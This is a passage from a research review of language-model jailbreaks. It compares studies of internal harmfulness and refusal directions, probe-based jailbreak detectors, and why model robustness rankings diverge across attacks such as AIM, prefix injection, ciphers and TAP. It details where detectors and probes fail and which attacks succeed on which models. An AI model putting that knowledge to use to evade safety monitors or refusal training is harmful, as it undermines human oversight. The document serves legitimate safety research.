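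In a stricter test, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) trained linear probes on benign prompts and plain harmful requests, then tested them on twelve jailbreak families absent from the training data. Across four models, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95, so the probes usually gave jailbreaks higher scores than benign prompts from real users. But at a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the probes caught only 19% to 42% of the jailbreaks.

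The ranking therefore transferred much better than the threshold. A misplaced threshold could also explain part of the low accuracy that Kirch and colleagues report. But their probes might have ranked unfamiliar attacks badly too, because detecting a jailbreak is a different task from predicting whether it will succeed.

Some of the ranking failures were real. The probe's AUROC on SAA, an attack that combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix, was 0.97 in Mistral but only 0.59 in Llama-3. How well a detector transfers to an attack can therefore depend on the model as much as on the attack.

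Studies can also disagree because they use different examples for comparison. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal states with those of benign and malicious reference prompts. In Llama-3, it detected 0.2% of SAA prompts at a 5% false-alarm target. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the malicious references with prompts shaped like SAA, it detected all of them, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. In Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Within each model, only the reference prompts changed, so the set of attacks a detector catches does not reliably show which attacks share a mechanism.

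Transfer can also work well. *BASIS* (2026) studied six types of prompt injection in Qwen3-8B, and a probe trained on any one type worked on the other five. Its average log-loss, a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the truth, was typically 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. These six types are more alike than role-play and ciphers are, since each slips an instruction into other text and one combines others. How well a probe transfers probably depends on how much the researchers' attacks differ.

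### Where researchers read harmfulness

The second conflict is about whether jailbreaks hide a request's harmfulness from the model. Ball and colleagues found that perceived harm fell in most of their models. Zhao and colleagues found that it stayed intact under some jailbreaks, as did Chua and colleagues under DAN. All three groups say they measure harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but they do not mean the same token.

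Zhao and colleagues take their measurement at the last token of the user's request. Ball and colleagues take theirs at the chat-template tag that marks the end of the instruction, where other researchers measure refusal. A jailbreak that blocked refusal without hiding the harm could therefore have lowered the measurement that Ball and colleagues call harmfulness.

They knew about this problem because Arditi and colleagues had linked the tag to the decision to refuse. As a check, they built a second harmfulness vector from the average over all tokens. With this vector, the drop in perceived harm was smaller in every model except MPT 7B, as expected if part of the original drop had been a drop in refusal. But the drop did not disappear, so some jailbreaks may also have made the requests look less harmful to the models.

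The choice of layer also makes results harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 of 32 and separate most clearly in layers 20 to 28. The two directions that Chua and colleagues computed from the model's answers also lie along nearly the same line at layer 12. Where directions coincide, a lower reading could mean less perceived harm, less refusal or both.

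Ball and colleagues read layer 16 in their 7-billion-parameter models and layer 20 in the larger ones, roughly halfway through each network. The studies may disagree because the directions coincide at those layers, but nobody has shown this in those models. Chua and colleagues chose layer 27 for their main comparison, which is a sensible place to tell two signals apart but also where the two-signal account is clearest.

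A reading can also be low because it comes from too early a layer, so a low reading there doesn't show that an attack has hidden the harm. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between a learned harm direction and the model's state at the last token, layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity for harmful prompts was near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more in late layers. For benign prompts, it stayed near zero on average.

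Even within one layer, the direction can depend heavily on which tokens are used to compute it. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed two directions from the same prompts and layer, one from the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens and the other from the last template token. The two directions were about 73° apart (cosine similarity 0.29).

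Both directions nevertheless separated harmful from benign prompts well, with AUROC values from 0.91 to 0.99, even when each was applied to states read using the other's method. Two directions can both separate the prompts even if they are at right angles. In the toy example from the first section, the harmful average was (5, 6) and the harmless average was (2, 2), so either coordinate alone would separate them. Two studies can therefore each find an accurate "harmfulness direction" and still measure different things, and an attack may lower the value along one direction while leaving the other high.

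Llorente-Saguer also found some support for separate signals of harm and refusal. The AUROC for detecting harm changed by at most 0.003 in versions of the models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Most of the models had about 1 billion parameters or fewer.

### Harm or the wording of the prompts

A harmfulness direction can also reflect differences unrelated to harm, because researchers usually take harmful and harmless prompts from different collections. AdvBench requests all end with a full stop, while the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca collection mostly do not. Llorente-Saguer removed punctuation before computing any directions, noting that it alone would nearly separate the two sets. The problem especially affects directions read at the last token of the request, because that token may be the full stop.

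Grammar could have a similar effect. AdvBench consists of direct instructions, whereas Chua and colleagues took their harmless prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, which vary more in form. The resulting direction may partly represent whether a text is a direct instruction. If an attack then rewrites the instruction as a description or an academic question, the harmfulness reading will fall even if the model detects the harm as well as before. This might partly explain PAIR's low reading.

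Wang and colleagues tested how far probes rely on such patterns. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions as benign. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to change their structure as well, the probes classified 83% to 100% as benign in the reported tests.

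A classifier that counted only words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. These failures were similar in the first, middle and last layers, so choosing a different layer would not have solved the problem.

The probes could separate their training sets by sentence structure and vocabulary, without detecting harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. The probe results are therefore evidence against this way of measuring harm, not evidence that the models lack an internal representation of it.

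In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a middle-layer probe separated harmful from benign prompts in one benchmark with an AUROC of 0.93, but it also separated two collections of entirely harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.79. An early-layer probe separated the two harmless collections better (0.87) than it separated harmful from benign prompts (0.64). A jailbreak may therefore lower such a probe's score by making the prompt less like one collection and more like another.

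Other evidence suggests that at least some directions track harm. Llorente-Saguer's directions came from AdvBench and Alpaca, but they also worked on two other sets of harmful requests and on harmless requests that superficially resemble them. This result is much better than the one in *False Sense of Security*, partly because AUROC does not depend on where the threshold is set. Steering provides stronger evidence. Adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction made models answer that a harmless request could cause harm, which should not have happened if the direction represented only punctuation or sentence structure.

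Matched prompts reduce the problem because the harmful and benign sets then cover the same mix of topics. Subtracting within each pair adds no further benefit, because the average of the paired differences always equals the difference between the two averages. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), for example, computed directions from 100 harmful and 100 benign goals on the same topics, and tested those directions on goals chosen to be unlike the originals.

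By this standard, Ball and colleagues, whose harmless questions kept most of the words of the harmful ones, have better controls than Chua and colleagues. Chowdhury and colleagues also used matched requests, and the contrast they measured weakened mainly at the template tokens, where Ball and colleagues found their drop. The two best-controlled results therefore agree fairly well once we account for token position, although role-play may also have made all requests seem less harmful.

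### Experiments that would settle the conflicts

To settle the conflict over transfer, researchers would need to intervene before the refusal signal forms. They could take successful jailbreaks from several families in one model and reset the signals for perceived harm, pressure to comply and refusal, one at a time, to their values for the same request without the attack, then let the rest of the model run without further intervention. If restoring perceived harm brought back refusal in every family, the attacks would share a cause. If it worked for ciphers but not for demands about how the reply opens, while restoring the refusal signal worked for both, those two families would share only the last step.

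The same prompts could show whether the probes failed because of their method. Researchers would train a probe on every family but one, with the same success rate in each family so that the probe could not predict success just by recognising the attack. They would then check whether it ranked successes above failures in the remaining family. If it ranked them well but classified them poorly, that would suggest a misplaced threshold. If the ranking was still no better than chance in models where vectors transferred well, that failure would be good evidence that success depends on different features in different attacks.

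Resolving the disagreement over harm recognition requires prompts that vary harm and wording independently. Each request could have four versions: a harmful command, a harmless command, a harmful description and a harmless description, all similar in length and with the same final punctuation. A usable harmfulness direction would separate harmful from harmless versions in both grammatical forms, but not commands from descriptions.

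Researchers could then add each jailbreak to all four versions and measure the direction in every layer, at the last token of the request and at the template tokens. This test works only for attacks that rewrite the request or place text before it, because text added after the request cannot change the states at earlier tokens. If the measurement for harmful versions fell to the harmless level at both positions, and restoring it brought back refusal, the attack would have worked by suppressing the model's representation of harm. If the measurement stayed high at the request and fell only at the template, the model would have represented the harm but failed to refuse.

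## Do internal differences explain why robustness rankings diverge?

Separate routes would explain diverging rankings only if models differ in which routes they resist best. Most of the evidence so far concerns what an attack changes inside a single model. To explain rankings, researchers would also have to show that models differ in this way and that the differences predict which attacks each model fails against.

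### Margins and weights

Suppose each model has a safety margin on every route, which is how far an attack can push the internal state along that route before the model stops refusing. Attacks rely on the routes to different degrees, and we can express this with weights. With two routes, the formula is

resistance = w₁ × M₁ + w₂ × M₂ − s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the model's margins, w₁ and w₂ are the attack's weights, and s is the attack's overall strength. The attack succeeds more often when the resistance is lower.

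If there is only one route, the second term disappears, and a model with a margin of 6 has more resistance than a model with a margin of 3 against every attack that uses the route. A stronger attack lowers the resistance of both models but cannot change their order, so every attack produces the same ranking.

With two routes, the order can change. In this example, the cipher has a weight of 0.8 for hiding the harm and 0.2 for blocking the refusal. The demand for an agreeable opening has these weights reversed, and s is 0 for both attacks.

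| | Margin against hiding the harm | Margin against blocking the refusal | Resistance to the cipher | Resistance to the opening demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Model C | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Model A is safer than model B against the cipher but less safe against the opening demand. Model C has the largest margin on both routes, so it ranks first against both attacks. Two models swap places in the rankings only when neither is better protected on every route.

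Measured rankings can also cross by chance. Suppose two models truly give harmful answers to 40% and 45% of requests under every attack, and researchers try each attack on 100 requests. If the answers are independent, the less robust model will look safer more than one time in five. A crossing is evidence for a second route only if the gaps are larger than chance would explain.

### A reversed ranking in older models

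The preprint by Ball and colleagues reports how often each attack succeeded on the same requests in the study's four original models. Two of these attacks are AIM, which tells the model to play an amoral character, and prefix injection, which tells it how to begin its answer.

| Success rate | Qwen1.5 14B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 97.73% | 96.59% | 92.61% | 68.47% |
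| Prefix injection | 66.19% | 66.48% | 84.66% | 86.08% |

The four models rank in exactly the opposite order against AIM and prefix injection. MPT is the most robust against AIM and the least robust against prefix injection, Qwen is the reverse, and the two Vicuna models in the middle swap places.

Qwen and Vicuna 13B differ by only four requests under AIM and one under prefix injection, so their order means little. The differences between MPT and Qwen, 29 percentage points in one direction and 20 in the other, are much too large to be this kind of noise.

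The pair was also picked because it shows a reversal. The preprint's main table covers 13 attacks, or 78 pairs, and six of those pairs rank the four models in exactly opposite orders. With only four models, we would expect about three such reversals if the orders were random, so finding one is not especially surprising.

The rest of the table shows more of a pattern. Qwen was the weakest model and MPT the most robust against all three prompts that assign an unrestricted role (AIM, evil_confidant and a "developer mode" prompt). The order was reversed for prefix injection, for a prompt that asks for a data file in a fixed format, and for one that hides the request among poems. This is roughly what we would expect if Qwen had a small margin against personas and MPT a small margin against unusual formats. But rules that forbid the wording of a refusal also constrain the answer's form, and they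 worked least often on MPT, which doesn't fit this pattern.

The internal measurements make the route explanation harder to defend. When Ball and colleagues plotted how each attack changed the models' states, AIM and prefix injection lay close together in both Vicuna models. The researchers describe both attacks as evoking an evil persona, presumably because prefix injection prescribes an opening in a villain's voice. If the two attacks act on the same routes, the two Vicuna models should rank in the same order under both. However, Vicuna 7B gave harmful answers to 64 more requests than Vicuna 13B under prefix injection and to 14 fewer under AIM.

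The explanation could still hold, because such a plot shows only the largest differences between attacks. Two attacks could look alike on it and still differ along a smaller direction that matters for refusal. Similarly, jailbreaks with large drops in perceived harm were not the ones that succeeded most often. We therefore cannot infer the weights from similarity on such a plot. The example shows that rankings can diverge considerably, but not whether internal routes are the reason.

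### The strongest attack on each model

Kirch and colleagues found that different attacks worked best on different models, even though every model received the same prompts.

| Model | Strongest attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Request for an encyclopedia article | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Developer mode | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prefix injection | 14% |
| Ministral-8B | AIM | over 90% |
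| Qwen2.5-7B | Prefix injection | over 60% |

The strongest attack can differ between models even when all attacks use the same route. Suppose one attack has a weight of 1 and a strength of 5, another has a weight of 2 and a strength of 8, and a model's resistance to each is weight × margin − strength. A model with a margin of 1 has resistances of −4 and −6, so the second attack is stronger. A model with a margin of 5 has resistances of 0 and 2, so the first attack is stronger. The model with the larger margin is still safer against both. A change in which attack is strongest is therefore weaker evidence for a second route than a change in which model is safest.

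The strongest attack also differs among recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models and counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. All three models faced PAP, which rewords requests persuasively, and TAP, which searches through many rewordings and keeps the promising ones. Across both attacks, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The newest model was the least robust to these attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each generation simply adds to one general margin of robustness.

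Rankings also change when researchers add jailbreaks to a test of plain requests. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Llama models that had looked robust to direct requests became several times more likely to give harmful answers under attack, and sometimes far more than that. Claude models held up well, and a few gave fewer harmful answers. *ForesightSafety Bench* describes Llama's defence as a superficial check on the input and Claude's as one that lasts throughout the answer, but the evidence for this claim about how the models work is behavioural.

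### How many factors the behaviour requires

If one margin explained everything, a statistical model with one number per language model should predict most results. Psychologists use such models to score exams, and the formula is very similar to the one for margins and weights. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied one to 81 models and 398 HarmBench requests:

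P(model passes the item) = σ(Σ aₖ(θₖ − bₖ))

The sum runs over the factors k. Each θₖ is a model's ability on factor k and corresponds to a margin. The weight aₖ is how much the item depends on that factor, and bₖ is the item's difficulty on it. The function σ turns the total into a probability. With one factor and positive weights, every item ranks the models in the same order.

The researchers held out a fifth of the results, fitted the statistical model to the rest and measured how well it predicted the held-out results. The table gives each version's average log-loss and the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the actual outcomes, which is calculated from the log-loss.

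| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability of the true result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.470 | 63% |
| One factor, with an extra number for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two unnamed factors | 0.287 | 75% |
| Three factors for types of request | 0.258 | 77% |

Most of the improvement in fit came from adding a parameter for each item that allows even a weak model to pass some of the time. Adding more factors improved the fit further, but by less, so one factor was too few. A poor fit to a simple one-factor formula therefore does not by itself show that models have several independent abilities.

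The factors that worked well also don't correspond to jailbreak routes. They separate direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model may do well on the last group simply because it has not memorised the text. Stewart and colleagues provide good evidence that refusal behaviour has several dimensions, but little evidence on whether role-play, ciphers and suffixes depend on different ones.

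Noise can make a single factor look like many. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a simulation in which the leading component explained only 24% of the variance when each model answered each prompt once, because random variation between answers hid the underlying structure. A factor analysis of attacks would need repeated answers to every prompt and enough models to estimate the factors.

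Broad differences between models seem more stable than the models' exact order. Deniz and colleagues recalculated their overall rankings with 10,000 random weightings of nine areas, including jailbreak resistance. Models stayed in roughly the same tier, but their order within a tier depended on the weights. A similar pattern across attacks would be consistent with a large general margin and smaller margins specific to each route.

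### Why safety training might leave different margins

Two models could have different margins because their developers trained them to refuse in different ways. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested this with base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Each model was trained in three ways: on example answers, on example answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and with ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training data came from the same collections, although the ORPO set was smaller.

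In all three models, each training method produced a different refusal direction. The directions from plain examples and from ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning examples. The components that influenced refusal also differed between methods. In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect after training on plain examples, while the MLP layers, which process each token separately, mattered more after the other two methods.

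The training methods also left different weaknesses. After training on plain examples, Llama gave harmful answers to 65% of role-play prompts but to only about 20–30% of prompts with a simple cipher or missing vowels. After training on reasoning examples, the rate for role-play and similar framings was about 10–17%, and after ORPO, nearly every attack failed. Qwen resisted framings better than the other two models but remained weaker against encodings. Even after ORPO, it gave harmful answers to 18.3% of the prompts with missing vowels.

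Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models that rely on attention heads for refusal are vulnerable to framings because those heads are sensitive to wording, while Qwen is vulnerable to encodings because it relies on the token-by-token networks. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it does not fit all of them. Gemma also relied mainly on those networks after training on reasoning examples, yet its remaining weaknesses were to framings. The base version of Qwen, before any of this training, already gave harmful answers to over 70% of the encoded prompts, so the new refusal components cannot fully explain its weakness. The researchers call the comparison of attacks preliminary because it used 60 prompts per attack.

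They also tested the nine trained models on two larger sets, one from WildJailbreak and the other combining direct requests with six kinds of attack. The models rank similarly by success rate on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. Most of this agreement reflects the training method, because the three ORPO models are the most robust on both sets. Within that group, the order of Llama and Qwen reverses between the sets, though the differences are small.

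### Differences that nobody chose

Margins could also differ by chance. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to base models from 75 pretraining runs, then looked for the best of 91 jailbreak templates on each trained model. The best template was the same in 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run with different safety-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

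The first figure measures how often chance in safety training and sampling changes which attack works best. The second figure is much lower and must come largely from pretraining. When a run was repeated with the same data and seed on different hardware, the new model's weaknesses were only slightly more similar to the original's than those of a model trained with a new seed. The most effective attack could therefore change even if the developer makes no deliberate changes.

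A model's overall robustness and its particular weak points may have partly separate causes, which is necessary for internal differences to explain why robustness rankings diverge. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in the models' average jailbreak success rates, the particular run 32%, and the safety-training seed 19%. But once the run had changed, also changing the data hardly altered which prompts worked.

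Many of these weak points are narrower than an attack family. The researchers estimated how strong each template was against a model and how readily the model refused each request, then subtracted both effects. The remaining results matched closely between models from the same pretraining run, but much less closely between models from different runs. Part of a model's vulnerability therefore depends on the particular combination of template and request. One margin per route would miss that part, as researchers who doubt general explanations would expect.

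### Shared representations and shared weaknesses

If internal differences explain why models fail against different attacks, models that are similar internally should fail against the same attacks. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

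They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest internal states in each model. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If a prompt's three nearest neighbours were 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 2, 3 and 4 in the other, the models would share two neighbours out of four, for a score of 0.5. The score can be computed even when the models' vectors have different lengths.

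The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength against one predicted its success against the other. Highly similar pairs never shared only a few weaknesses, though some dissimilar pairs also shared many. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then trained one model on another's answers to harmless requests to make the two more similar, mixing in the first model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. In three pairs of models, this increased both similarity and jailbreak transfer, although the first model never saw the second model's answers to harmful requests. This experiment gives much better evidence than the correlation did that internal representations affect which jailbreaks work, though the training could have changed other things as well.

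Angell and colleagues show that internal similarity matters, but their evidence about rankings is only indirect. The similarity score comes from harmless prompts and doesn't measure perceived harm, refusal or any other route. It also predicts whether the same prompts will tend to work on two models, which can share weak points even if one is much more robust overall. The study doesn't show which internal differences change the order of models in the rankings.

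### Predicting success from internal states

A more direct test would use a model's internal states to predict how often attacks on it succeed. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* comes close for one model, Llama-2-13B. The researchers used system prompts to give the model different personality traits, then attacked it with LAA, which refines a prompt using the model's token probabilities. They trained a linear probe to distinguish successful from failed attacks from the model's internal states before it began to answer.

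Across six system prompts, the average projection onto the probe's direction correlated at 0.94 with the success rate, but the researchers had trained the probe on those same six conditions. On 15 ordinary role prompts that users had shared online, the correlation was 0.61. This still shows that internal states can help predict how well the same attack will work under conditions the probe has not seen. However, both tests varied the prompts given to a single model, so they do not show whether the projection predicts differences between models. The researchers also do not claim that the direction causes the differences in success rate.

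The choice of measure also matters. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, trained an internal harm score to separate harmful from harmless requests and applied it to 100 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 27 of them. A successful attack had a higher harm score than a failed one only 22% of the time.

The researchers present this as a warning about filters, which would mostly stop attacks that were going to fail anyway. It also fits the account in which attacks hide the harm, since a low harm score predicted success 78% of the time. Differences between kinds of jailbreak explain part of this, as the figure fell to 67% after the researchers removed the average difference between them.

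A second readout, trained on whether attacks had succeeded, did much better. It ranked a success above a failure 93% of the time on new requests, and 87.5% of the time on a kind of jailbreak that was absent from its training data. This is more encouraging than the poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found, but the jailbreaks that Luo and colleagues used were probably more alike, because they were all templates placed around the same requests. On a more varied collection, the readout's score fell to 72.5%, compared with 65.1% for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt.

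These studies predict which prompts will succeed on a given model or which system prompts will weaken it. Nobody appears to have measured how jailbreaks bypass refusal inside many models and used the results to predict the models' ranking against a new attack. The proposed link between internal differences and diverging rankings is therefore untested. Outsiders cannot test it on the reversal between Grok 4 and Gemma4-31B, because Grok 4 is a closed model.

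### Other reasons for diverging rankings

Attack effort is an alternative explanation for diverging rankings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tried 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a made-up code within the prompt. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests in Mistral-7B, about five times the average. If researchers tune an attack on one model and apply it unchanged to others, the first model may rank lower only because the attack suits it best. But more effort does not always change the ranking. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that estimating the cost of finding a jailbreak in other ways changed the estimates but not the ranking of models.

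The choice of grader can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), requests in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when graded by a search for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when graded by a language model. A phrase search could easily miss a refusal in another language, so a model that tends to answer in the language of the request would rank as weak against this attack even if its answers were safe. The study also found that the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks, so researchers should give every model the same number of attempts.

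System prompts can reverse the order of models under a single attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, LAA succeeded on 2% of requests in Llama-2-7B and 14% in Llama-2-13B under default conditions. When a system prompt described each model as conscientious, the rate rose to 58% for the 7B model and stayed at 14% for the 13B model. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were almost equal by default, at 88% and 90%, but a prompt describing them as extraverted changed the rates to 80% and 38%. The prompts may well act through internal mechanisms, but these results show that a model's margin depends on its setting. If developers' default system prompts differ, a ranking compares the prompts as well as the models.

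Rankings may also diverge because some models have been trained against specific attacks. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) found that DeepSeek models were sometimes safer under well-known jailbreaks than with no attack, and attributed this to training against common templates. Such training could teach a model to recognise a template without making the internal mechanism it exploits harder to bypass. The model would then rank well against the well-known attack but poorly against a new one that works the same way.

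A model may resist an encoding attack only because it cannot read the request. A weak model may therefore look safe against a cipher that a more capable model decodes and answers. Researchers can check for this by giving each model harmless requests in the same cipher. Poor decoding seems unlikely to explain Grok 4's high score against ciphers, since it is probably at least as good at decoding them as the smaller Gemma4-31B. A provider's filter could explain the score instead.

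### A test of the explanation

The decisive test would be to measure route margins in many models, use them to predict how the models rank against attacks not used in the measurement, and compare those predictions with ones based only on behaviour. The models that Chang and colleagues released would be a good starting point. They share the same architecture and safety training, and those with 1 billion parameters come from 75 pretraining runs. Because these models are small, the test should also include larger open models from several developers.

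The first step is to express margins on a scale that is comparable across models, since vectors of the same length can have different effects in different networks. Researchers could use the distance between a model's average states for harmful and harmless requests as the unit. In the toy example from the first section, the projections of these averages were 7.8 and 2.8, a distance of 5. If lowering the projections of harmful requests by 3 made the model stop refusing half of them, its margin would be 3/5, or 0.6.

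Researchers would measure one margin by lowering perceived harm at the request and letting the rest of the model respond, and another by lowering only the refusal signal. They could also measure margins for movement away from the Assistant character and for pressure to continue an agreeable answer. They would use plain harmful requests throughout, so that no jailbreak could affect the margins.

The second step is to estimate the attack's weights without using its success rate. Researchers could run the attack on a few separate models and record how far it moves each signal on the same scale. Lower perceived harm also lowers refusal, so they would have to reset the harm signal before measuring the attack's direct effect on refusal. They could then combine these weights with the margins to predict how all the other models would rank.

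Next, the researchers would attack those models and compare the actual ranking with the predicted one. They should hold out entire attack families, since a new template from a familiar family would be too easy a test. All models should get the same prompts, number of attempts, system prompt and grader. For encoded requests, the researchers should also check that each model can decode the text.

Success rates are noisy, which lowers their correlation with even a perfect prediction. Chang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. They estimate these reliabilities by comparing one half of the answers with the other. If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected value is 0.60/√0.72, or about 0.71.

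Predictions from internal states have to beat a good prediction from behaviour. A high correlation would not be enough, because a model that resists most attacks will probably resist the next one too. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* provides a demanding comparison by placing models near one another when they give similar answers, then predicting the jailbreak success rate for a new model from its neighbours. Combined with a one-factor model and the new model's own results on five prompts, this method was off by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 for the one-factor model alone. Harmless prompts worked about as well as typical harmful ones for placing the models.

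That study predicted overall success rates and rates for different kinds of harm, so researchers would have to adapt the method to predict rates for each attack family. They should also include a behavioural model with several factors, since it could predict crossings without access to internal states.

The fairest comparison would focus on where the robustness rankings cross. Researchers could subtract each model's general robustness and each attack's general strength from the success rates, then test whether the margins predict what remains. A one-factor model predicts that only noise will remain, so identifying which models are safest overall would not help it on this part of the test.

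If the margins predicted these differences better than behaviour did, an experiment could test whether the margins also cause the differences. Researchers would train two copies of one model, strengthening a different signal in each. The copy with a larger margin against hidden harm should improve mainly against attacks that hide harm, and the copy with a stronger refusal signal mainly against attacks that block refusal. Which copy is more robust should then depend on the attack. HARC offers a hint of this, since strengthening signals that CodeAttack leaves inactive helped least against CodeAttack, but it changed both signals together rather than separately.

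If a behavioural model with several factors predicted the crossings as well as internal measurements did, the differences between attacks would be real and stable, but the internal measurements would not improve the forecast. If neither method predicted the crossings even though repeated tests gave the same rankings, the weak points would probably be specific to particular models, templates and requests, and a few margins per model would not be enough to explain the rankings.
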